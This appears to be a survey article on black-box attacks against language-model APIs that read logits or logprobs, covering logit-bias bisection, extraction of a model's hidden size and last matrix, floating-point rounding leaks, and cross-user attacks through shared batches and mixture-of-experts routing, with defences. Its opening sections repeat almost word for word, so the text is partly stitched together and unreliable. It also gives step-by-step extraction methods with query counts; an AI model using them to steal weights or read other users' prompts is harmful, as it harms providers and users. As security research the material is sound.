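# Black-box attacks on language models that observe only logits: threat models, assumptions and practicality

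## What does an attacker with only logits see, and what is a batch?

A large language model extends a text one small piece at a time. Many companies that offer such a model keep its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on their own servers. Customers send requests to the model and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). A black-box attacker has the same access as a customer and can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights or any other value inside the model.

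Some services return not only text but also scores for the pieces of text that the model could have produced at each point. The scores show how far the chosen piece was ahead of the others, and they change measurably when something in the calculation changes. An attacker can use them to measure properties of a secret model, or to guide a search for inputs that make it err. In laboratory set-ups, researchers have also used scores to corrupt the answer to another person's request, or to read the request itself. This is possible because servers process requests from several people together, in a batch. Whether any of these methods works against a real service depends on exactly what the attacker can see and control.

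### From a prompt to a token

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. At each step the model condenses all the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and a last matrix turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write this final step as

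z = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden vector, W the last matrix and z the list of scores. Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one possible next token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits (between 4,096 and 8,192 entries in the LLaMA family, against 32,000 tokens), and that mismatch helps an attacker who wants to measure the model.

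To get probabilities, the server applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and, given the prompt "The capital of France is", outputs logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "a". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Under greedy decoding, the server picks the most probable token, "Paris". If it samples instead, it picks "Lyon" about one time in four. The server then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

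Most services that report scores give log probabilities (logprobs), which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities. In the example, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

Now add 5 to every logit, making them 7, 6 and 5. Every exponential grows by the same factor, e⁵ or about 148, and so does their total. The factor cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + exp(z₂ + c) + …) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

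Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 7, 6 and 5 (66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%), so someone who reads only logprobs cannot tell which set the model produced. The gaps between tokens are the same in logprobs as in logits, with "Paris" exactly 1 above "Lyon" in both. A full set of logprobs is therefore a full set of logits shifted by one unknown constant per step, and either can be used to compare tokens within a step.

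Changing a single logit does change the probabilities. Some APIs have a logit bias setting, which adds a number to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A bias of 2 on "a" lifts it level with "Paris", at 42% each, while "Lyon" falls to 16%. *Better Language Model Inversion*, a work on recovering hidden prompts, describes how an attacker can use this setting to measure token probabilities.

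## What does an attacker with only logits see, and what is a batch?

A large language model extends text one small piece at a time. Many companies that offer such a model keep its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on their own servers. Customers send requests to the model and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). Like a customer, a black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs through the API, but cannot see the weights or any other value inside the model.

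Some services return text together with scores for the pieces of text that the model could have produced at each point. The scores show how far the chosen piece was ahead of the other candidates, and they change measurably when something in the calculation changes. An attacker can use them to measure properties of a secret model or to guide a search for inputs that make it err. In laboratory set-ups, researchers have also used scores to corrupt the answer to another person's request or to read the request itself. Those last two attacks are possible because servers process requests from several people together, in a batch. Whether any of these attacks works against a real service depends on exactly what the attacker can see and control.

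### From a prompt to a token

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. At each step the model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and a last matrix turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describe this final step, which amounts to

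z = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden vector, W the last matrix and z the list of scores. Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one possible next token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits (between 4,096 and 8,192 entries in the LLaMA family, against 32,000 tokens), and that mismatch helps an attacker who wants to measure the model.

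To get probabilities, the server applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For the prompt "The capital of France is", a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might produce logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "a". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by the total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Under greedy decoding, the server picks the most probable token, "Paris". If it samples from these probabilities instead, it picks "Lyon" about one time in four. The server then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

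Services that report scores usually give log probabilities (logprobs), which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities. In the example, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

Now add 5 to every logit, making them 7, 6 and 5. Every exponential grows by the same factor, e⁵ or about 148, and so does their total. The factor cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + exp(z₂ + c) + …) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

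The probabilities are still 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so someone who reads only logprobs cannot tell whether the logits were 2, 1 and 0 or 7, 6 and 5. The gaps between tokens are the same in logprobs as in logits, with "Paris" exactly 1 above "Lyon" in both. A full set of logprobs therefore gives the logits up to one unknown constant per step, and either can be used to compare tokens within a step.

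Changing a single logit does change the probabilities. Some APIs have a logit bias setting, which adds a chosen number to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A bias of 2 on "a" lifts it level with "Paris", at 42% each, while "Lyon" falls to 16%. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains how an attacker can use this setting to measure hidden logprobs. Suppose the service reports only the logprob of the most likely token. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest bias on "a" that makes it the most likely token. That bias, 2, is the gap between the two tokens' logits, so the logprob of "a" must be −0.41 − 2 = −2.41, which the service never reported. Each extra binary digit of precision takes about one more query.

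### Between text and weights

Attackers can thus hold quite different amounts of information while all of them remain outside the model. For the example prompt, the levels look like this:

| What the attacker gets | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Text only | "Paris" |
| Logprob of the top token | "Paris", −0.41 |
| Logprobs of the top two tokens | "Paris", −0.41; "Lyon", −1.41 |
| All logits | 2, 1, 0 |
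| The weights | All logits for any prompt, and every value computed on the way to them |

An attacker who sees only text can still estimate probabilities, if the server samples, by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. Distinguishing a probability of 24.5% from one of 24.6% this way takes hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas an attacker who receives logprobs to a few decimals can see the difference in one reply. The attacks on other users depend on differences of that size or smaller.

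With white-box access, the most complete kind, the attacker has the weights and can run the model locally. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how a small change in any internal value would change the output. The attacker can also run as many trials as their hardware allows, without paying the provider or appearing in its logs.

Researchers disagree on what to call the middle levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes logits and logprobs as "grey-box" access, and so does *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares two models' scores to find out what further training changed. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) classes access to the full list of probabilities as black-box and only raw logits as grey-box. The security literature commonly uses "black-box" more broadly, to include access to logits. Hayes, Shumailov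 and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, call the model black-box although their attacker reads its logits. This broader usage fits the definition given at the start, since a score that the API returns is an output like any other. However, two "black-box" results may then assume very different access to the model. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, begin with an API that returns every logit, which they call a strawman because they knew of no production model that offered it.

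### How a server fills a batch

So far we have considered one request at a time. Real servers rarely work that way, because of the two phases that each request goes through. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes these phases in terms of the forward pass, a single run through the model's layers. In the first phase, prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It stores vectors for each token in a memory area called the key-value (KV) cache, for use in later steps. In the second phase, decode, the server produces the answer one token per forward pass, using the cache to avoid processing the earlier text again.

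A batch is the set of requests that go through the model together in one pass. Decoding a single request at a time wastes hardware, because the processor has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token and spends most of its time doing so. If thirty requests share a pass, the server fetches the weights once and produces thirty tokens.

Memory limits how large a batch can grow. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the widely used vLLM server, calculates that a model with 13 billion parameters needs 800 kilobytes of cache per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens. A few tens of such requests would have filled the memory of a processor of that time. The number differs for newer hardware and models, but it gives an idea of how many places in a batch an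 attacker would have to occupy to surround a victim's request.

Early servers assembled a fixed group of requests and waited for the slowest to finish before starting the next group, so the places of shorter requests sat idle. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of model serving, the Orca system replaced this with continuous batching, in which finished requests leave after every step and waiting ones can take their places. A request can therefore share its batch with different requests over time, including ones in a different phase. Suppose requests A and B are decoding while C waits. In the first step, A and B gain one token each, and B finishes. In the second, C joins and the server runs C's prefill while A gains another token. From the third step on, A and C decode together.

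Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*, the documentation of a popular open-source library, shows how a scheduler makes these choices. Each pass has a token budget. By default, the scheduler first serves requests that are already decoding, then those partway through prefill, then new requests in order of arrival. If a prompt exceeds the remaining budget, the server splits it into chunks and spreads them over several passes, which is called chunked prefill. One pass may therefore contain part of one user's prompt alongside single answer tokens from a dozen other users.

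An outsider sees none of this. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for making outputs repeatable, points out that the number of requests, the number of tokens, the mix of lengths and each token's slot can all change from one step to the next. An attacker who wants a stable neighbour may still have one for a while. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which studies leaks through the rounding of a model's internal values, assumes that once two requests are both decoding, they stay together until one finishes, because moving a request midway would take a lot of work to reorganise its cache.

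The assumption is plausible for two requests on one machine, but it has limits. Hugging Face's server can evict a running request when memory runs short and resume it later. Even while the two requests stay together, others keep joining and leaving the batch. Some services also run prefill and decode on separate hardware, as *SnapStream* (2025) describes. On those services, an attacker's answer tokens would not be processed in the same pass as a victim's prompt tokens. Large providers also run many copies of a model, so two requests that arrive at the same instant may land on different machines.

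Users who share a batch expect not to notice it. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) describe this requirement as isolation, meaning that no request in a batch may affect the output of another. In a dense model, which sends every token through all of its weights, each output mathematically depends only on its own request, although rounding on real hardware can let other requests in the batch affect it slightly.

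### Experts and their capacity

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models weaken that separation by design. Some of their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and picks a few of them. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores. This saves computation. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it applies only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters to any one token.

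Popular experts could receive far more tokens than the others, so many implementations set an expert capacity, the maximum number of tokens that one expert processes in a batch. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

capacity = k · C · B · T / n, rounded to a whole number

Here B is the number of requests, T the number of tokens in each, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and C a slack factor that the operator chooses. With 8 requests of 12 tokens, 8 experts, two experts per token and a slack factor of 1, each expert has room for 24 tokens. When an expert is full, the server may send a further token to another expert or drop it (token dropping). A dropped token still passes to the next layer, but without the full expert's contribution.

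*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) examines expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it reaches capacity. Under either rule, what happens to one user's token can depend on which other tokens are in the batch. An MoE model does not necessarily have this dependence, since standard Mixtral, for example, sets no capacity limit.

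### What an attack needs, and what it can do

Some attacks need only the attacker's own requests, so it hardly matters who else is using the service. Carlini and colleagues recover the size of a model's hidden vector this way. An attacker who wants an application's hidden prompt, the instructions its operator places before the user's text, can also work from replies to its own queries. Such an attacker needs an account, a budget and the right kind of scores.

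Other attacks aim at a different user whose request is in the same batch. That request is the target input: the attacker wants either to read it or to change its answer. Küchler and colleagues study the most powerful version, in which the attacker has altered the model's architecture before deployment and planted a mechanism that copies data between users. An attacker who can only send queries has to make do with whatever dependence between requests already exists. Six conditions then decide how much a result means:

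- Whose logits the attacker sees. A service normally returns scores only to the person who sent the request. Hayes and colleagues assume more, because their attacker judges every attempt by the logits of the target input. If the attacker knows the wording of that input, it could submit a copy of its own while it prepares the attack.
- Co-location, meaning that the attacker's request is in the same batch as the target input. Every attack on another user needs this at least once.
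- Position in the batch. Hayes and colleagues place the target last, because the routing rule they study fills the experts in batch order. Yona and colleagues have to swap the order of the victim's entry and their own between two queries. The rounding attack of Foerster and colleagues carries no such requirement.
- Control of the other entries. Hayes and colleagues let the attacker supply everything except the target. Foerster and colleagues test batches of two, and suggest that in a batch of N an attacker could send N − 1 identical requests to the same effect. Some attacks also call for all-attacker batches, made up only of the attacker's own inputs, in which to test guesses.
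- Repetition of the target input. In the attack by Yona and colleagues the victim's prompt has to appear beside the attacker's inputs again and again. Foerster and colleagues need to record only one shared run, and can test their guesses afterwards without the victim.
- A local copy of the model. Yona and colleagues use one to prepare their inputs and to interpret the logits that come back. For Foerster and colleagues it is optional, but without it they need all-attacker batches and greedy decoding. An attack that cannot do without a local copy is confined to models whose weights the attacker can obtain.

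These conditions describe the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, two of the headings under which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning. NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, which here can be disclosure, wrong output or loss of service. Disclosure ranges from a technical fact about the model to the full text of a stranger's prompt. Output can be wrong because an input leads the model into error, or because the attacker has changed the answer to somebody else's question. Hayes and colleagues demonstrate one form of loss of service, a "denial-of-expert" attack, in which the attacker's tokens fill the expert that the victim's tokens would have used. The server stays up and the victim still gets a reply, though it may be a worse one.

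## Which scores do deployed services return?

OpenAI's API can return up to 20 logprobs for each position in a reply, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model, returns none. Even when a service hides its scores, a customer who can set a logit bias can work them out from the model's choice of tokens alone.

None of OpenAI's recent models returns all logits. Depending on the model, a customer gets the logprobs of the top few tokens, one logprob for each emitted token, or only the tokens.

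### What customers could see in late 2026

OpenAI lets customers of its Chat Completions API request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs, according to the API's reference page, *Create chat completion*. Customers can also add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit. OpenAI warns that support for these settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

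OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out logprobs for GPT-6 Astra in its entry for 3 September. It also rules out custom values of temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. The entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the GPT-6.1 models contain no such exclusions, but they don't confirm that scores are available either.

The most detailed evidence for several GPT-5 models comes from *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum in which customers compared replies from the company's newer Responses interface. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the emitted token, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These failures look more like a fault than a policy, since OpenAI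 has a separate error message for customers who aren't allowed to request logprobs. The users who posted their settings had switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow.

Logit bias is also available outside OpenAI. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used it on three open-source programs for serving models: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They also give OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies, as an example of an API with this setting, citing its documentation.

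| Model or server | Scores in a reply | Logit bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions, where the model supports the settings | Up to 20 logprobs per position | −100 to 100 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | Not stated | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | Logprob of the emitted token; alternatives unreliable | Not tested | Users' tests, 2026 |
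| GPT-5.1 | Up to five logprobs per position | Not tested | Users' tests, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | None | Not tested | Users' error reports, 2026 |
| vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp on researchers' machines | Attack used tokens only | Up to 100 in the tests | Chen and Gong, October 2026 |

Commercial services therefore can't all be described as returning one score per emitted token and offering no logit bias. OpenAI still documents more access than this for its general interface, while GPT-6 Astra returns less. The OpenAI rows apply only to OpenAI, because Google, Anthropic and other companies each set their own rules.

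Access to logprobs at OpenAI may well shrink further. A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the company's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since o1-preview, although the tests on GPT-5.1 and its successors show exceptions. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, on 14 January 2027, according to the model list in its *Create chat completion*.

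### How OpenAI restricted its interface

OpenAI once returned logprobs for the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the answer. Customers could get them by combining the logprobs setting with echo, which repeats the prompt in the reply. A single query with a 100-token prompt could then show how the model scored the possible continuations at each point in the prompt. OpenAI blocked the combination around September 2023.

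An attacker could still collect scores from generated tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed how to do this when the service returned five logprobs and allowed biases on up to 300 tokens. They gave four tokens a bias large enough to bring them into the top five, and kept the model's usual first choice in the list as a reference. If B is the bias, y the reported logprobs and z the original logits, then for a promoted token i and the reference token R

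zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the earlier example, "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "a" a logit of 0. With a bias of 10 on "a", the service reports about −0.0005 for "a" and −8.0005 for "Paris". Subtracting the bias from the difference of 8 gives −2, the true gap. (Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the sign of B reversed, but the sign used here follows from their definition of a biased logprob.) Each query yields four new gaps, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

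They also found a partial substitute for the lost prompt scores. The attacker gives one token a bias large enough that the model keeps repeating it, and gives four others a smaller bias that brings them into the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token, so each position in the reply shows the scores for a slightly different prompt. A reply of m tokens then yields 4m gaps instead of four.

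Even a single reported logprob can be enough. Suppose the service shows only the top token's logprob and accepts no bias other than −1. Putting that bias on "a" lowers the probability of "a" slightly, which raises the logprob of "Paris" from −0.408 to −0.349. The original probability of "a" follows from the change:

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

where y and y′ are the logprobs of "Paris" before and after. The result is 9%, as it should be. For a rare token the change is tiny and rounding errors can swamp it, so Carlini and colleagues recovered scores much less precisely this way.

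Both methods depend on the bias changing the reported logprobs. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. In March 2024 OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs it reports, though customers can still use the bias to change which token the model emits.

This would leave a loophole if the service reported the unbiased logprob of whatever token it emitted, because an attacker could force the model to emit any token and read its score. The user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI masks the score of an emitted token outside the top 20, which would close the loophole, but OpenAI does not mention this in its description of the settings.

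Carlini and colleagues also considered stricter measures. A provider could remove logit bias, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack. A provider could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, but this would only make the attack about ten times more expensive, because an attacker can do without logprobs.

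### Finding a hidden score by bisection

The binary search from the previous section, also called bisection, works even when the bias changes only which token the model emits. If b is the tipping point, the smallest bias that makes the target token win, then

logprob of target = logprob of top token − b

With a top logprob of −0.5 and a tipping point of 6.2, the target's logprob is −0.5 − 6.2 = −6.7.

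The attacker finds the tipping point by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Suppose the attacker assumes a range of 0 to 40. The target wins with a bias of 20, so the tipping point is below 20. The target also wins at 10 but loses at 5, so the tipping point is between 5 and 10. Tests at 7.5 and 6.25 narrow this to between 5 and 6.25. After 12 queries, the range is 40/2¹² wide, or just under 0.01.

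If the service reports no logprobs, the attacker learns only the gap between the two tokens. But the gaps for the whole vocabulary are enough to calculate the probabilities, because they add up to 1. In the three-token example, the other two tokens score 1 and 2 below "Paris", so the probability of "Paris" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 66.5%.

Searching for one token at a time is slow. At 12 queries each, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 1.2 million queries for a single prompt. Carlini and colleagues therefore biased many tokens at once, so that each reply showed which of them had come out on top and gave information about all of them. They measured how many queries each method needed per logit, and how many binary digits of the result agreed with the true value:

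| What the attacker reads | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, changed by the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only, changed by the bias | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only, simple binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only, best parallel search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the best method needs about 15 times as many queries as the method that reads five logprobs, or roughly 370,000 per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The extra queries are a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants complete lists of logits for thousands of prompts, but a minor one for an attacker who needs to compare only two or three tokens.

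Bisection also needs stable answers. Under greedy decoding, the model either outputs the target token at a given bias or doesn't. If the server samples, the target and its competitor both appear when their biased scores are close, so the attacker has to repeat each query and count how often each token appears. A customer of GPT-6 Astra cannot avoid this by setting the temperature to zero. Reasoning models add another difficulty because their intermediate text may differ between queries and change the scores the attacker is trying to measure.

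### What rounding reveals

Bisection finds the gaps between logits, but in exact arithmetic it cannot find the logits' absolute values. Any bias has the same effect on the output whether the logits are 2, 1 and 0 or 7, 6 and 5. Chen and Gong found that an attacker can tell such cases apart on real servers, because computers round the result when they add the bias.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits shows the effect. Below 10 it can store numbers in steps of 0.01, but from 10 upwards only in steps of 0.1. Suppose that two models produce logits with the same gap of 1, and that an attacker adds 0.50 to the first token and 1.53 to the second:

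| Original logits | Exact sums | Rounded sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50 and 8.50 | 10.00 and 10.03 | 10.0 and 10.0 | Tie |
| 9.00 and 8.00 | 9.50 and 9.53 | 9.50 and 9.53 | Second token wins |

If the server picks the first token in a tie, the two models emit different tokens. Their probabilities without the bias are identical, so the attacker has learned something that a complete list of logprobs would not show.

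Servers commonly add biases in binary32, a 32-bit format in which the gap between adjacent numbers doubles at every power of two. Chen and Gong compare logits of 30 and 28 with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. In both cases, the attacker adds 2 to the first token and slightly more than 4 to the second. With the first pair, both sums reach 32, where the gap widens, and rounding removes the small excess, so the tokens tie. With the second pair, the sums stay below 32 and the excess is kept, so the second token scores higher.

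Their full method recovers the exact logits of two tokens. It takes at most 52 queries if the logits are positive:

1. Two queries select the tokens. The first, without any bias, shows the model's top choice, and the second suppresses that token to reveal another.
2. Up to 23 queries find the gap between them by bisection, down to the last step that the number format can store.
3. Three queries determine which token wins a tie.
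4. The attacker then pushes both tokens towards a power of two with biases that keep them level, and adds one small step to the token that loses ties. Beyond the power of two, the winner follows a pattern that repeats every four steps. Up to three queries find where in this pattern the top token's logit lies.
5. Up to 21 queries locate the logit itself by another bisection.

One exact logit is enough to determine the constant shared by all the logits. An attacker who has already found the gaps between that logit and all the others can then calculate every original logit. The constant is of little use by itself, but it provides information that earlier methods for recovering a model's last matrix could not obtain.

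The limit of 52 queries depends on several assumptions. The logits must be identical each time the attacker repeats the prompt, and the server must decode greedily and break ties by a fixed rule. The server must round each bias separately and then perform a single rounded addition. The attacker has to know this arithmetic and an interval that contains the top token's logit. The permitted bias must be large enough to bring both tokens' logits to a power of two. The attacker does not need any reported scores or another user's request in the batch.

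The method depends heavily on knowing the interval. Chen and Gong tested it on 11 open models with between 14 million and 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each. They chose one interval per model by looking at the true logits of eight other prompts, which a real attacker could not do. The method recovered both logits exactly in all 504 cases that fell inside the interval. In the 200 cases outside it, the method gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times.

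They then let the attacker try several intervals, check the answers against each other and switch to a different pair of tokens when the checks failed. They used this version to attack a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. On each server, the attack succeeded on all 128 prompts, including the 64 that Chen and Gong had kept aside until the method was final. It took about 119 queries per prompt on average, which is a more realistic figure than 52, although the attacker still had only two intervals to search. With 34 intervals, on another small model, the average rose to 2,428 queries.

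All of these servers ran on the researchers' own machines under fixed settings, and Chen and Gong tested no commercial service. A busy service would be harder to attack because its batches change, which could change the logits partway through an attack. When they varied the batch size from one to eight on two small models, the logits moved by up to five of the smallest steps in the number format. The method worked on all 16 prompts at batch sizes of one and four, but it recovered a different pair of logits at each size for 15 of them. Occasional wrong answers are less of a problem as long as the logits stay fixed. In a simulation where 10% of answers were wrong, the basic method almost always failed, but repeating queries until the evidence was strong enough recovered 2,502 of 2,520 cases, with about 243 queries each.

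Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding any bias prevents this. In the calculator example, logits of 9.50 and 8.50 become 0 and −1, and so do logits of 9.00 and 8.00. Every later step then starts from the same numbers, so an attacker can't use a bias to tell the two models apart. Many programs already subtract the maximum when they calculate the softmax, but this doesn't help if they add the bias first, because the rounding has already happened.

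Chen and Gong checked this on sets of logits that differed only by a constant. In 38,968 comparisons, the original procedure chose different tokens 2,578 times. Subtracting the maximum after applying the bias left that number unchanged, while subtracting it before the bias reduced the number to zero. Subtracting first hardly affected ordinary use of logit bias. It changed none of the tokens chosen under 9,216 random bias settings, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices where the bias made two tokens' logits almost exactly equal. The order of other settings also matters, because a penalty for repeated words can depend on the absolute size of the logits.

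Subtracting the maximum logit from every logit hides only a constant shared by all tokens. The differences between the tokens' logits remain, so an attacker can still recover them by bisection if the service accepts a logit bias.

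## What do logits reveal about the model and its hidden prompt?

An attacker who recovers the gaps between logits, by any of the methods in the previous section, can use them to calculate the dimension of the model's hidden vector and most of the information in its last matrix. The gaps also contain some information about everything in the prompt, including instructions that an application's operator has placed before the attacker's text. Attacks on the model and on the prompt both use only the attacker's own requests.

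### Why logits give away the hidden size

The model calculates its logits as z = W · h, where h is the hidden vector g(p). The last matrix, W, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has d entries, as does h, and d is called the hidden size. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of the token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the results.

Suppose that the vocabulary has five tokens, the hidden size is 2 and an attacker sends three prompts:

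| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit, prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logit, prompt 3, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The attacker sees only a list of five logits for each prompt. The third list is the sum of the first two because the third hidden vector is the sum of the first two. A fourth list would also be a combination of the first two, because any hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its logits are the same combination of the first two lists.

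In general, if Q is the table of logits with one column per prompt, and H is the table of the hidden vectors, then

Q = W · H

and the rank of Q, the number of independent lists in it, is at most d. It equals d once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, as long as W itself has rank d.

To find the rank, the attacker calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction. For the table above they are 12.60, 3.37 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden size is 2. Real servers round their results, so the last value is never exactly zero. If rounding turned the 7 in the table into 7.01, the third singular value would be about 0.0035. The attacker therefore looks for the largest ratio between one value and the next. Here the first value is about four times the second, and the second is about 950 times the third.

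Logprobs work as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, and subtracting each list's average removes it. The attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary, since slightly more than d tokens per prompt are enough to find the hidden size, d.

The same calculation also yields W, but only up to an invertible transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

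so a model with last matrix W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · h would produce exactly the same logits. In the example, one choice of G changes the row of token C from (1, 1) to (1, 2) and the hidden vector of prompt 1 from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). The logit is 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 before the change and 1·(−1) + 2·2 = 3 after it.

Carlini and colleagues tested both calculations on six open models. For five of them, the calculated hidden size was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, but its logits span only 757 dimensions. With the best choice of G, the typical error in the entries of W was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random numbers.

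### What the attack found at OpenAI

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five commercial models that were available on 1 January 2024. They used the method that reads the top five logprobs under a logit bias:

| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find it | Cost to find it | Cost of the whole last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
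| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also extracted the matrix for ada with under 20 million queries and for babbage with under 40 million, then deleted the data.

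These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs (see the previous section) and OpenAI has retired the first three models.

Even at those prices, the attacker got only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the last matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers contain nonlinear steps and the argument above works only for a matrix product. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last matrix alone. They were concerned because this was the first time anyone had extracted exact weights from a deployed language model.

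An attacker might be able to remove the ambiguity in W by using the fact that providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits. Each entry can then take only a few values, and in principle only one choice of G would put every entry on a permitted value. Finding this G is NP-hard in general, so no one knows an efficient method that works in every case, but particular cases could be easier.

A provider can also make the measurement misleading by adding extra columns to W, at right angles to the real ones, and filling the matching entries of each hidden vector with random noise. The extra columns must be weak enough not to disturb the model's answers but strong enough to produce plausible singular values. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look like a model with a hidden size of 1,024.

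### A leak that customers can use

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's API didn't always give the same answer to the same query, apparently because several slightly different copies of the model were running. To tell the copies apart, the researchers left the two most likely tokens unbiased in each query and identified the copy by the gap between those tokens' logprobs.

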